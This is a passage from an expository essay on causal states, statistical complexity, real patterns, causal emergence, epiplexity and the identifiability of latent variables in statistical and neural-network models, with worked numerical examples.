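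Observed groups can also be too fine. In a nematic liquid crystal, rod-shaped molecules tend to line up, and physicists call their average direction the director. The rods have no front or back, so if an observer recorded the director as an arrow, whether it pointed left or right along a given line would be pure chance. Treating opposite arrows as the same would lose no predictive information, so the causal states are coarser than the recorded directions. A record can also be too fine in some respects and too coarse in others.

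Shalizi and Moore's most extreme example is a litre of ideal gas with its pressure and energy measured once a year. The molecules mix so thoroughly between measurements that last year's readings don't help predict this year's, and every history therefore belongs to the same causal state. More frequent readings could have predictive value, so choosing the observables includes choosing how often to observe.

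The step from histories to microstates is less secure than the rest of the argument. It works if the present microstate determines the earlier readings, as it does in classical mechanics. Shalizi and Moore also allow random dynamics, under which the step can fail. The machine with states A and B could be at B after one 1 or after fifty, so the detector's infinitely many causal states can't be groups of the machine's present states. They describe what one can infer about the machine from the record, which is still a matter of fact but makes them less like temperature or pressure.

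Shalizi and Moore admit they can't explain several things about macrostates. Many good macroscopic variables are extensive, meaning they add up across a system's parts, as energy and volume do. This is possibly because totals over many nearly independent parts behave very regularly. Almost all good variables are also derivatives of thermodynamic potentials, the energy-like functions from which physicists calculate a system's properties, but this may be only because physicists selected the potentials for that purpose. Shalizi and Moore also assume, without proof, that we can treat a large mechanical system statistically.

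The theorems don't explain why temperature is so widely useful. The director is useful for liquid crystals but not for magnets, whereas temperature works for gases, magnets and liquid crystals, and plays a similar part in each. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that good variables depend only on the questions we ask. A realist could take it as evidence that some variables are better than others across most questions.

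### Changing the task

The theorems concern one task, predicting a record from its own past. Other tasks can require different features even for the same record.

We can also read a record backwards, inferring earlier observations from later ones. Suppose a café serves soup, pie or curry each day. After soup, it serves pie or curry with equal probability, and after either of those, it serves soup or pie with equal probability. To predict tomorrow's meal, we only need to know whether today's was soup, which takes 0.92 bits. To guess yesterday's meal, we need to know which of the three was served today, because soup always follows pie or curry, usually pie, while curry always follows soup and pie can follow anything. This takes 1.46 bits, even though the mutual information between past and future is 0.46 bits in either direction.

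*Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) reviews the standard constructions for predicting forwards, backwards and in both directions. The detector's printout is a renewal process, in which each 0 restarts the pattern. Marzen and Crutchfield describe this class in *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes* (2014). According to *Statistical Signatures of Structural Organization* (2015), renewal processes have the same complexity in both directions. In general, though, a forecaster and a historian may need different features for the same series.

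Another task is to generate new records with the right statistics. For the detector's printout, this takes much less memory than prediction. The machine has two states and spends half its time in each, so simulating it takes 1 bit, while prediction takes 2.71. A forecaster can't use the same two states, because the printout doesn't always show which one the machine is in. After a 0 and three 1s, for example, the machine is at A with probability 1/4 and at B with probability 3/4.

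This doesn't contradict the minimality theorem, which compares only partitions of histories, whereas A and B are states of a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen Markov chain produces the readings. As *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines* (2011) points out, different hidden Markov models can generate the same process, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to them. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* treats the figure of 1 bit as an underestimate of the complexity. That is correct if complexity means the memory needed for prediction, but if the question is how the printout was made, the correct answer is that the machine has two states.

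The gap can be much wider. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) discusses a small hidden Markov model called mess3, whose output has uncountably many causal states, too many to number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each causal state corresponds to a different set of probabilities for the hidden states, often called a belief state. Researchers have also looked for belief states inside language models. If the causal states are finite or countable in number, relabelling the readings never changes the complexity. If there are uncountably many, researchers may use a version of entropy for continuous quantities, and *Statistical Signatures of Structural Organization* warns that this version depends on the coordinates. The value of the complexity is then partly conventional, but the choice of coordinates doesn't affect which histories are equivalent.

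### Quantum memory and the ranking of processes

Statistical complexity also assumes a classical memory, whose states we can always tell apart. A quantum memory can store causal states as physical states that overlap, so no measurement can distinguish them perfectly. *Occam's Quantum Razor* (2011) showed that quantum models can simulate many processes with less memory than the best classical predictor. The saving is largest when the causal states give similar forecasts, because their quantum versions can then overlap almost completely.

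Aghamohammadi, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2016), in *The Ambiguity of Simplicity*, found that switching from the classical to the quantum measure of complexity can reverse which of two processes is simpler. They studied the Ising chain, a row of atomic magnets, called spins, that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Reading from left to right, once we know the latest spin, earlier ones don't help us predict the next, so there are two causal states. Heating the chain brings these states closer to being equally common, and the classical complexity rises towards 1 bit. The quantum complexity rises at first but then falls, because the forecasts from the two states become more alike. Of two fairly hot chains, the hotter one can therefore be more complex by the classical measure and simpler by the quantum one.

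Their formulas give the same reversal for two blinking lights. A red light repeats its last reading with probability 0.6, whether that was on or off. A blue light stays on with probability 0.9 and stays off with probability 0.8.

| Light | Classical memory | Quantum memory | Information shared by past and future |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.03 bits |
| blue | 0.92 bits | 0.55 bits | 0.37 bits |

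The blue light is simpler than the red light in classical models, but the order reverses in quantum models. Aghamohammadi and colleagues argue that a better quantum model could not restore the classical order, because no quantum model can use less memory than the information shared by past and future. The blue light therefore needs at least 0.37 bits in any quantum model, while an existing quantum model of the red light needs only 0.08. They also prove a general theorem implying that if quantum memory is ever smaller than classical memory, the two measures must rank some pair of processes in opposite orders. *Error-tolerant witnessing of divergences in classical and quantum statistical complexity* (2017) describes an experiment in which such a reversal was observed in a quantum simulation of an Ising chain.

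*The classical-quantum divergence of complexity in modelling spin chains* (2015) concludes that complexity seems to be "an observer-dependent concept", and Aghamohammadi and colleagues suggest that appeals to simplicity in physics may be "fundamentally subjective". These conclusions go further than the results require. Once we specify classical or quantum memory, the amount needed is a matter of fact. The quantum models also have one state for each causal state, so they group histories in the same way. The choice of memory changes only how much is needed to store the groups, and hence which process counts as simpler.

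### Finding causal states in real data

The theorems assume that we know the exact probability of every sequence, which nobody does for a real system. Shalizi and Moore point to algorithms that converge on the correct causal states with enough data, under mild statistical assumptions. With less data, the researcher's choices can affect the result.

*Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) shows how large this effect can be. Its method compares all models of a certain type with one to five causal states, about 36,660 models, and gives smaller ones a higher initial probability. One test used a process that prints 0 or 1 with equal probability, except that every 0 is followed by a 1. This process has two causal states and a complexity of 0.92 bits. With fewer than 64 readings, the method ranked a one-state model highest. At 64 readings, it gave the correct structure a probability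 of 78.7 per cent, but the plausible range for the complexity was still 0.82 to 1.80 bits. At 16,384 readings, the probability of the correct structure was 99.998 per cent.

On another process, when data were scarce, a strong preference for small models made the estimates of complexity too low, and a weaker one made them too high. The difference became minor with enough data, much as the choice of programming language matters less for long sequences in Kolmogorov complexity.

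However, more data can't correct a model class that excludes the true process. The detector's printout has infinitely many causal states, and a model with five states can store at most 2.32 bits, so none of the 36,660 candidates could reach 2.71 bits. A larger class would help only up to a point, because some states are nearly identical. The chance of a 0 is 0.455 after ten 1s and 0.458 after eleven, and telling these apart by counting what comes next would take tens of millions of readings. An analyst with a realistic sample would sensibly merge the two states, but how many states to merge would depend on the sample size and on how much error the analyst would accept.

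### Does the method remove the choice of model class?

Crutchfield, James and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding and Designing Complex Systems*, argue that earlier methods for building models from measurements were subjective because the modeller had to choose a class of models. They say that the introduction of causal states in 1989 "solved the subjectivity problem". *Reductions of Hidden Information Sources* describes the causal-state model as a "preferred representation for modeling". *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010) treats it as the standard against which to compare other models.

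The claim correctly describes how the theory defines its answer. The mango shopper's line was the best only among straight lines, whereas the theorems compare causal states with every possible partition of the histories. Two researchers who knew all the probabilities and wanted to predict the whole future would have to agree on the causal states, even if they preferred different kinds of model. This is a much stronger result than most learning methods can offer.

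A researcher with a finite dataset may still have to choose a model class, as *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* has to. The claim also doesn't fix the observables or the target. Crutchfield and colleagues allow the target to be a coarse-graining of the future, and a forecaster who wants to know only whether it will rain may need fewer distinctions than one who wants the whole weather record.

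Whether the process is stationary also depends on the observables. Suppose a mine produces mostly green stones and a few blue ones, in constant proportions. A record of the stones as "green" or "blue" is stationary, but a record of them as "grue" or "bleen" is not, because most are grue until 2100 and bleen afterwards. An observer who kept the second record before 2100 and assumed that it was stationary could calculate its causal states correctly from all the readings so far, but would wrongly expect most stones after 2100 to be blue.

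## Choosing a level of description

The choice of observables determines the causal states, but the modeller still needs a reason to choose some observables over others. A physicist can describe a jar of argon by listing the position and velocity of every atom or by giving only the total energy, and the two descriptions have different causal states. The obvious reason to prefer the energy is convenience. Some philosophers and scientists have looked for a better reason, such as how much a description compresses the data or how well it predicts, and others have tried to define convenience precisely.

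### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked in what sense beliefs exist if nobody can match each one to a particular brain state. He argued that beliefs are patterns in behaviour, and that there is a general test for whether a pattern is real. A bit map of a picture lists the value of every dot. The picture contains a real pattern if some description of it is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

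To illustrate this, Dennett had a program draw the same black bars in six pictures of 900 dots each and flip some of the dots at random. You can send one of these pictures by describing the bars, which takes few bits, and then saying which dots to flip. The entropy formula gives the average number of bits needed for these corrections.

| Share of dots flipped | Bits needed for the corrections |
|---|---|
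| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% (two pictures) | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

At 50 per cent noise, the corrections take as many bits as the bit map, so no trace of the bars remains. At 33 per cent, a viewer could easily miss the bars, but a description slightly shorter than the bit map still exists, so the pattern is real by Dennett's test. Geometry Matters reproduces a similar demonstration by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse. A 65-kilobyte image file compresses to 1 kilobyte when it shows a clean checkerboard, to 30 kilobytes with moderate noise, and not at all with complete noise.

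Dennett's other main example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step. The rule doesn't refer to moving objects, yet a group of five cells called a glider reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. To find out where a glider will be after 100 steps on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, one can apply the rule a million times, once per cell at each step, or one can divide 100 by 4 and move the glider 25 cells. The shortcut takes far less work but is less reliable, because it fails if the glider hits something.

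Dennett also allowed that two people could find different patterns in the same data. One might describe simple bars with many exceptions, and the other a more complicated shape with fewer. Both could make money by betting on what comes next, and Dennett thought there might be no fact about which pattern was right. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a later book by Dennett, mentions the proof that causal states are unique but leaves open what it means for his view. The proof would settle the matter if both people wanted the best possible forecasts of the whole future. But someone who accepts more losing bets for a simpler scheme isn't making a mistake about the data.

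By Dennett's test, patterns at several levels can all be real. An engineer can treat an iron bar as continuous material while a physicist treats it as a lattice of separate atoms. Wallace (2024) applies Dennett's idea to conflicts between such descriptions in physics and finds it only part of the answer. The other part, he argues, is that a theory's mathematical structure matters more than its list of what exists.

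### Who supplies the description?

Dennett admitted that some well-defined things are trivial, such as the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain all the socks a person has ever lost. In 2007, the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter test. A real pattern must be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions beyond the data already collected, and it must carry information that other real patterns don't. The lost-sock centre fails because it doesn't help predict anything. In the Game of Life, a single object made up of a glider and a distant block of cells would also fail, because it adds no information to what the glider and the block provide separately.

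Requiring patterns to be projectible raises Goodman's problem again, because records of emeralds examined before 2100 compress equally well with "green" and with "grue". The length of a description also depends on the language used, as it does for Kolmogorov complexity, and a picture of 900 dots is small enough for this to matter. Patterns that shorten the description by thousands of bits would still count as patterns in almost any reasonable language, but faint ones, like the bars at 33 per cent noise, might not.

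Even with a fixed language, there may be too many patterns to choose from. The philosopher McAllister points out that empirical data exhibit many patterns, and he criticises an earlier account, by James Bogen and James Woodward, for giving no coherent way to tell which are evidence of a real phenomenon. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Millhouse also thinks that compressibility isn't enough to make a pattern real. He proposes that a pattern is less real the more interpretation it takes to find it in the data. A smiling face in a cloud would not count as very real, because the viewer has to decide which wisps are the mouth and ignore most of the others.

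*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the way data scientists work complicates Dennett's view of high-level models as compressed versions of a system's fine-grained behaviour. A weather forecast, for example, is much shorter than a list of what every molecule of air is doing, but nobody could recover the list from the forecast. The forecast is valuable for what it predicts, so a measure of prediction may be better than a measure of compression for comparing levels.

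### Predictive efficiency

Shalizi and Moore compare levels by asking how much of what a forecaster has to remember is actually informative about the future. Let E be the mutual information between a record's past and its future, and C its statistical complexity. The predictive efficiency is

E / C,

which can't be more than 1.

They work this out for a cubic centimetre of argon whose temperature, pressure and number of atoms are fixed. The only macroscopic variable that can still fluctuate is the internal energy, which has an entropy of 33.3 bits. If somebody reads it every millisecond, each reading leaves 4.4 bits of uncertainty about the next, so E is 33.3 − 4.4 = 28.9 bits.

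| Description of the argon | Time step | C | E | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| internal energy | 1 millisecond | 33.3 bits | 28.9 bits | 0.87 |
| microstates | 1 nanosecond | 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits | 3.3 × 10²⁰ bits | 0.5 |

The two rows use different time steps, but Shalizi and Moore point out that matching the steps would increase the energy's advantage. With a reading every nanosecond, the energy's efficiency would be almost 1, and with a reading every millisecond, the microstates' efficiency would be almost 0. They define a coarse description as emergent from a finer one if it is more efficiently predictable. Some coarse descriptions are less efficient than the finer one, which Crutchfield calls submergence.

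The energy scores higher at either time step, but its score also depends on the instrument's precision. If a better instrument added ten unpredictable binary digits to each reading, C would rise to 43.3 bits while E stayed at 28.9, so the efficiency would fall to 0.67 even though the readings were more accurate.

A high efficiency doesn't guarantee that a description is useful, either. For example, sealed jars on a shelf may contain different numbers of atoms, but the number in each jar never changes. A record of that number has an efficiency of 1, but it would not help anyone track how a jar's energy fluctuates.

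Shalizi and Moore don't claim that efficient levels of description are more objective than others. For a flowing liquid, one can record the density at every point or only the overall totals. The totals are probably not enough to predict the local densities, and predicting the totals takes much less information than the local densities contain. On their view, the two descriptions coexist because people use them to answer different questions.

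### Can a coarse description carry more causal information?

Hoel (2016) claims in *When the map is better than the territory* that a coarse description of a system can be more informative about causes than a complete fine-grained one. To measure this, Hoel imagines an experimenter who sets the system to each of its states equally often and records which state comes next. Effective information (EI) is the mutual information between the state the experimenter set and the state that followed. It is high when each state reliably leads to a different next state.

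Hoel gives the example of a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves to one of those seven at random, and from the eighth it stays where it is. If the experimenter sets all eight equally often, the eight possible next states are also equally likely, which gives an entropy of 3 bits. Setting one of the first seven leaves log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, of uncertainty about what follows, and setting the eighth leaves none. Therefore

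EI = 3 − (7/8) log₂ 7 ≈ 0.54 bits.

Merging the first seven states into a group A and calling the eighth B gives a coarser description, in which A always leads to A and B always leads to B. If an experimenter sets the system to A and B equally often, the EI is 1 bit, which is higher than for the eight-state description. Hoel calls this causal emergence and compares it to an error-correcting code, in which a sender gets a message through a noisy channel by using fewer but more reliable signals.

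In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Aaronson objected that the gain comes from changing how often the experimenter sets each state. Setting A and B half the time each means setting the eighth state half the time, rather than one time in eight as in the fine-grained calculation. We can check this by using the same frequencies at both levels.

| How often the experimenter sets each state | EI with eight states | EI with A and B |
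|---|---|---|
| all eight: 1/8 each | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| the eighth: 1/2; the other seven: 1/14 each | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With the second set of frequencies, the next state has an entropy of 2.40 bits at the fine level. Knowing the state that the experimenter set reduces this to 1.40 bits on average, a difference of 1 bit, which is the same as for A and B. Hoel compares the first figure in the top row with the second figure in the bottom row. When the frequencies match, merging states cannot increase the information, because of the data processing inequality.

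Hoel replied in the comments on Aaronson's post that the data processing inequality doesn't rule out causal emergence, just as it doesn't rule out reliable communication over a noisy channel. But engineers define a channel's capacity as the most information it can carry with the best choice of input frequencies, and for the eight fine-grained states this is already 1 bit. Grouping the states is a good way to find those frequencies, but it doesn't raise the capacity. Hoel also suggested in his 2016 paper that nature might set a system's states with frequencies that suit the coarse level. Aaronson answered that unknown influences could also produce many other frequencies.

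Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, accepts that the theory shouldn't depend on equal frequencies, but still recommends them at each level. Otherwise, an electrician testing a light switch would have to weight its positions by the atoms involved, which electricians don't do. This is a good reason to set a switch to "on" and "off" equally often, but it doesn't show that a person who also knew about the atoms would learn less from the test.

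The new theory replaces EI with a score that combines how sufficient causes are for their effects and how necessary they are. In one version, the score is the mutual information divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states. Aaronson's objection no longer removes the gain. With the second set of frequencies in the table, the eight states score 1/3, because they carry 1 bit out of a possible 3, and the two groups score 1. But the coarse description now scores higher only because it has less unused capacity. If a thousand states scattered among themselves instead of seven, the fine-grained description would still carry 1 bit, but its score would drop to about 0.1. The score therefore measures something closer to Shalizi and Moore's efficiency than to the amount of causal information.

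In his new version, Hoel also no longer looks for a single best level. He follows a path from the finest description to a coarse one, merging states along the way, and measures how much each level adds to the score. Different paths can pass through different levels, and Hoel lists relying on one chosen path as a limitation. Merging states doesn't raise the score if every fine-grained state leads to exactly one next state and no two lead to the same one. The complete microstates of classical mechanics behave like this, so for them any causal emergence would come from leaving something out of the description. Hoel considers it an open question whether fundamental physics meets this condition.

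Another criticism, from Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee, is that Hoel's macroscopic variables can make interventions ambiguous, as total cholesterol does. Hoel's 2025 version of the theory discards groupings whose dynamics are inconsistent with the fine level, which should exclude many of these cases.

Other researchers have tried to define emergence without choosing a coarse-graining. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a theory by Fernando Rosas and colleagues that defines emergence using synergy, the information that several parts provide only in combination. For example, an observer must see both of two tossed coins to learn anything about whether they match. The definition needs no coarse-graining, but the theory's method for detecting emergence in data still requires someone to supply a macroscopic variable.

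### Putting a price on detail

*Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues, 2014) explicitly treats the choice of level as a practical one. Its method, state space compression, starts from a fine-grained system and four things the scientist has or specifies: the probabilities for how the system changes, an observable to predict, a measure of error, and weights for how much each future moment matters. It then searches for a set of coarse states, a way of assigning fine states to them, rules for how the coarse states change, and a way of predicting the observable from them. The best combination has the lowest total penalty, which includes penalties for prediction errors, computation and the initial measurement.

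One of their examples is a flock of birds. The microstate gives the position and velocity of every bird, but the scientist may only want to know where the centre of the flock will be. Suppose that tracking 1,000 birds predicts the centre to within 1 metre and takes 1,000 units of computation per forecast, while tracking only the centre and its average velocity predicts it to within 5 metres and takes 1 unit. If a unit of computation costs as much as k metres of error, the totals are

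1 + 1,000k for the birds and 5 + k for the centre.

Tracking every bird is better if k is below about 0.004, and tracking the centre is better if k is above that. The birds' behaviour determines the errors but not k. Causal states, by contrast, are defined without a penalty for memory.

Wolpert and colleagues point out that a brain also has to predict its surroundings with little computation, because computation uses calories and produces heat that the body has to get rid of. For an animal, then, the demands of a more detailed description are a biological fact rather than a matter of taste, and two species could need different descriptions of the same surroundings.

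### Structure for an observer with limited time

Computation can change how much information an observer is able to use, although Shannon's measures take no account of this. In 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues defined a quantity called usable information, which depends on the family of predictors available to the observer. It is the amount by which X reduces the uncertainty about Y when the observer makes the best use of X that the family allows:

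I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where V is the family and each H_V is the average uncertainty left by the best predictor in it.

Two fair coins, for example, carry 1 bit of information about whether they differ. But suppose the observer's predictors can only compute a weighted sum of the two readings and turn it into a probability. No choice of weights does better than guessing, so the usable information is 0. Adding a column that records whether the coins differ raises the usable information to 1 bit, even though the column is computed entirely from the two readings. The data processing inequality rules out such an increase for mutual information. This helps explain why engineers spend time computing new features from data they already have.

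Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the structure that an observer can learn from what looks random to that observer. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and pick the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term, calculated for P*, is their time-bounded entropy. For one of Dennett's pictures, the program would describe the bars and the level of noise, and the remaining bits would identify the flipped dots. Pure noise has low epiplexity because a very short program can assign equal probabilities to everything. A simple repeating pattern also has low epiplexity, but unlike noise, it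 also has low entropy.

The same data can look random to one observer and predictable to another. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits. If it turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits. But if the generator is secure, an observer without the seed can't realistically tell the output from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that for such generators the time-bounded entropy is close to the full length of the output, while the epiplexity stays close to a constant. The result assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.

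A shorter time limit can also give an observer more structure to learn. In the Game of Life, somebody with unlimited time needs only Conway's rule, a very short program. Somebody without time to run the rule for thousands of steps has to learn how gliders and other objects behave, which takes a longer program. Finzi and colleagues conclude that a limited observer can learn more structure than the process that generated the data contains. Gliders are therefore useful features for an observer who has time to recognise them but not to run the rule for every step.

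Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, considers a deterministic simulator of financial crises. A model can learn a great deal from the simulated prices if it has to discover the pattern itself, but the epiplexity of those prices can collapse once the model has the simulator's code. The order of the data can also affect what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse, even though the total Shannon information is the same in both directions.

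Epiplexity requires a time limit and a programming language but, unlike most measures that researchers use to judge data, no target. Finzi and colleagues can't search every program, so they estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method adds up how far a network's error during training exceeds its final error. A more rigorous method, which trains one network on data generated by another, usually gives lower figures, though the two methods often rank datasets similarly. The estimates depend on which networks the researchers try, and a high value doesn't guarantee that what a network learned will help with any particular task.

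## When data determine the hidden variables

Two networks can learn the same structure from the same data and still represent it with different latent variables. If only one set of latents fits the data, anyone who models the data well enough should arrive at that set. Otherwise, the latents depend on something besides the data, such as the form of the model or randomness in training. Statisticians distinguish these cases by asking whether a model is identifiable.

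### What identifiability requires

Let θ stand for everything adjustable in a model, and let P_θ be the probabilities that the model gives to all possible observations. The model is identifiable if

P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂,

so that no two versions of it make exactly the same predictions. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the example of a coin. If θ is simply the chance of heads, enough tosses will reveal it. But suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is above zero. The chance of heads then depends only on μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives heads 84 per cent of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. No number of tosses can tell these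 apart, however good the statistician.

Most useful results show only that the data determine the latents up to a stated set of changes. Some changes are harmless, such as swapping the names of two latents, but others can turn one feature into a different one.

### Rotating two abilities

Suppose a psychologist explains the scores on two tests by two latent abilities, verbal (v) and numerical (n). Across the population they are independent, and each has a standard Gaussian distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Measured from the average, the scores are

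first test = 3v + n and second test = v + 3n.

A colleague prefers to talk about general ability (g) and a leaning towards numbers (l), where

g = (v + n)/√2 and l = (n − v)/√2.

These are also independent standard Gaussians, and in terms of them the scores are

first test = 2.83g − 1.41l and second test = 2.83g + 1.41l.

A person with v = 1 and n = 1 has g = 1.41 and l = 0, and both pairs of formulas give that person a score of 4 on each test. The two psychologists make the same predictions about everybody, so no amount of test data could show whether general ability is one of the basic traits.

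If we plot each person as a point with coordinates v and n, switching to g and l amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees. Any other angle φ would also work:

z₁′ = z₁ cos φ + z₂ sin φ and z₂′ = −z₁ sin φ + z₂ cos φ.

Rotating two independent standard Gaussian latents doesn't change their joint distribution, because its density depends only on a point's distance from the centre. The decoder, the function that turns latents into observations, only has to undo the rotation and then work as it did originally. This holds whether the decoder is a pair of simple sums, as here, or a deep neural network. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) gives the same argument for any number of Gaussian latents.

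Spirtes's variables C and D, which mixed the positions of two particles, were suspicious because they were correlated. General ability (g) and the leaning towards numbers (l) are uncorrelated, so we can't doubt them for that reason. Together, g and l produce the same partition of people as v and n, since we can calculate either pair from the other. But g alone sorts people differently from v alone. The data therefore determine the pair of latents as a whole without determining the individual features.

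### Why the Gaussian case is special

Now suppose that v and n can each be only +1 or −1, with equal probability. If g is 1.41, both abilities must be +1, so l is 0. If g is 0, the abilities differ, so l is either 1.41 or −1.41. The new variables are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, so a psychologist who wants independent abilities can rule them out.

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the latents are independent and non-Gaussian, and that each observation is a weighted sum of them. Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich proved in the 1950s that the data then determine the latents apart from their order, sign and scale. The scale is undetermined because doubling a latent and halving its weights leaves the observations unchanged. Adding independent variables generally makes the result more Gaussian, so ICA finds the latents by searching for the weighted sums of the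 observations that look least Gaussian. Engineers can use ICA to separate several voices recorded together by several microphones.

Weighted sums are a strong restriction, since light, shadow and perspective don't combine that way in a photograph. Without this restriction, independence is much too easy to achieve. For example, we could record the height and weight of every adult in a town, then replace each weight with its percentile among adults of the same height. At every height the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they are independent of height, yet the two numbers still determine the weight. We could therefore call height and this percentile the two independent sources of the data.

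We could also start from weight and use the percentile of height among people of the same weight, or start from body-mass index. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that changing the order of the recorded variables gives a different solution. Darmois published this construction in 1952, and Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised it in 1999. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, making the latents non-Gaussian doesn't rule out these alternatives, because one can stretch each new latent to match the original's distribution.

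### The search for disentangled representations

In the 2010s, many researchers hoped that neural networks would learn the real factors behind images without using labels. They wanted disentangled representations, in which changing one factor, such as the position of an object, changes only one entry of the vector that represents the image. Most used variational autoencoders (VAEs), in which an encoder network turns each image into a short list of numbers, called latents, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from them. The methods differed in the penalties they added to make the latents more independent.

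Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can recover independent latents from images alone without further assumptions. Any two or more independent latents with a probability density can be replaced, in infinitely many ways, by new latents that have the same distribution but all change when any one of the old latents changes. One can construct such a replacement, even for non-Gaussian latents, by stretching each latent until it is Gaussian, rotating the result, and then undoing the stretching. Both sets of latents can produce exactly the same images, so a method given only images can't determine which set generated them.

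Under the theorem, a method can still succeed if its inductive bias happens to suit the data, so Locatello and colleagues also tested six methods in practice. They trained each one on seven sets of artificial images with known factors, using six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination, or 12,600 models in all. (A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights.) They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement.

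The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variation in scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the seed accounted for the other 41. Locatello and colleagues conclude that seeds and settings seem to matter more than the method. Combined, they do account for more, at 63 per cent, but penalty strength added only 22 percentage points, less than the method explained. These shares also depend on which six strengths the researchers tried.

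Choosing a good model without labels was just as hard. Locatello and colleagues took the settings that scored best in one run and trained a new model with them, using a different random seed. On the same dataset and measure, the new model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 80.7 per cent of trials. This fell to 59.3 per cent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 per cent, barely better than chance, when the measure changed as well. They also found no reliable sign that models with higher scores needed fewer examples to learn later tasks. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures don't always capture the same notion of disentanglement, so the goal itself depended partly on which measure the researcher chose.

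These results concern pre-2019 methods and small artificial images. But the theorem also applies to larger networks, and researchers have since focused on finding extra information or assumptions that rule out the unwanted hidden variables.

### Adding a label or a clock

One kind of extra information is a variable that affects the latents. Suppose the psychologist tests pupils at several schools and records which school each pupil attends. The test formulas are the same everywhere, and verbal and numerical ability are independent within every school, but the average or spread of each ability may differ between schools.

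| School | Correlation between v and n | Correlation between g and l |
|---|---|---|
| both abilities have variance 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the average of v is higher, variances unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| v has variance 4, n has variance 1 | 0 | −0.6 |

The third school rules out g and l, because they aren't independent there. The second school doesn't help. If the schools differ only in their averages, every rotation of the abilities still gives independent latents in each school.

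Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved a general result of this kind for nonlinear decoders. Let u be the extra recorded variable, such as a class label or the time. Their model assumes that the latents are independent once we know u:

p(z | u) = p₁(z₁ | u) × p₂(z₂ | u) × … × pₙ(zₙ | u).

Each latent's distribution must belong to an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussians, with k parameters that vary with u. The decoder must map different sets of latents to different observations (before any noise). The variable u must also take at least nk + 1 values whose effects differ enough. Two Gaussian latents whose averages and variances both change therefore require at least five schools.

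Under these conditions and a mild one on the noise, the data determine the latents up to a reshaping of each one and a linear mixture of the results. Slightly stronger conditions usually remove the mixture, leaving only the order of the latents and the reshaping undetermined. The mixture remains in the case in the second row of the table, where the latents are Gaussian and only their averages change.

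Reshaping is often harmless, since a one-to-one conversion doesn't change the partition. But Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that the simplest models of this type recover only the square of each latent, so they can't distinguish −2 from 2.

In a simulation with five latents and 40 groups of 1,000 observations, Khemakhem and colleagues recovered latents whose average correlation with the true ones was more than 0.95. An ordinary VAE and two of the disentanglement methods failed on the same data. The result is encouraging, although the researchers had generated the data to satisfy the theory's assumptions. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists the guarantee's requirements for a real VAE, including infinite data, an infinitely flexible decoder and training that finds the best possible solution. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew their claim that the proof covered discrete data, such as counts or words,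 after finding an error in it. Their experiments still suggest that something similar may hold for such data.

The order of observations can replace a label. If v changes slowly from day to day while n varies at random, yesterday's g helps predict today's l, even though yesterday's v doesn't help predict today's n. A psychologist can therefore reject g and l by requiring independence across days as well as within each day. Hyvärinen and colleagues review a 2017 theorem that extends this to nonlinear decoders. If each latent's dependence over time is strong enough and sufficiently non-Gaussian, the data determine the latents except for their order and a transformation of each that preserves or reverses the ranking of its values.

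### Interventions and sparsity

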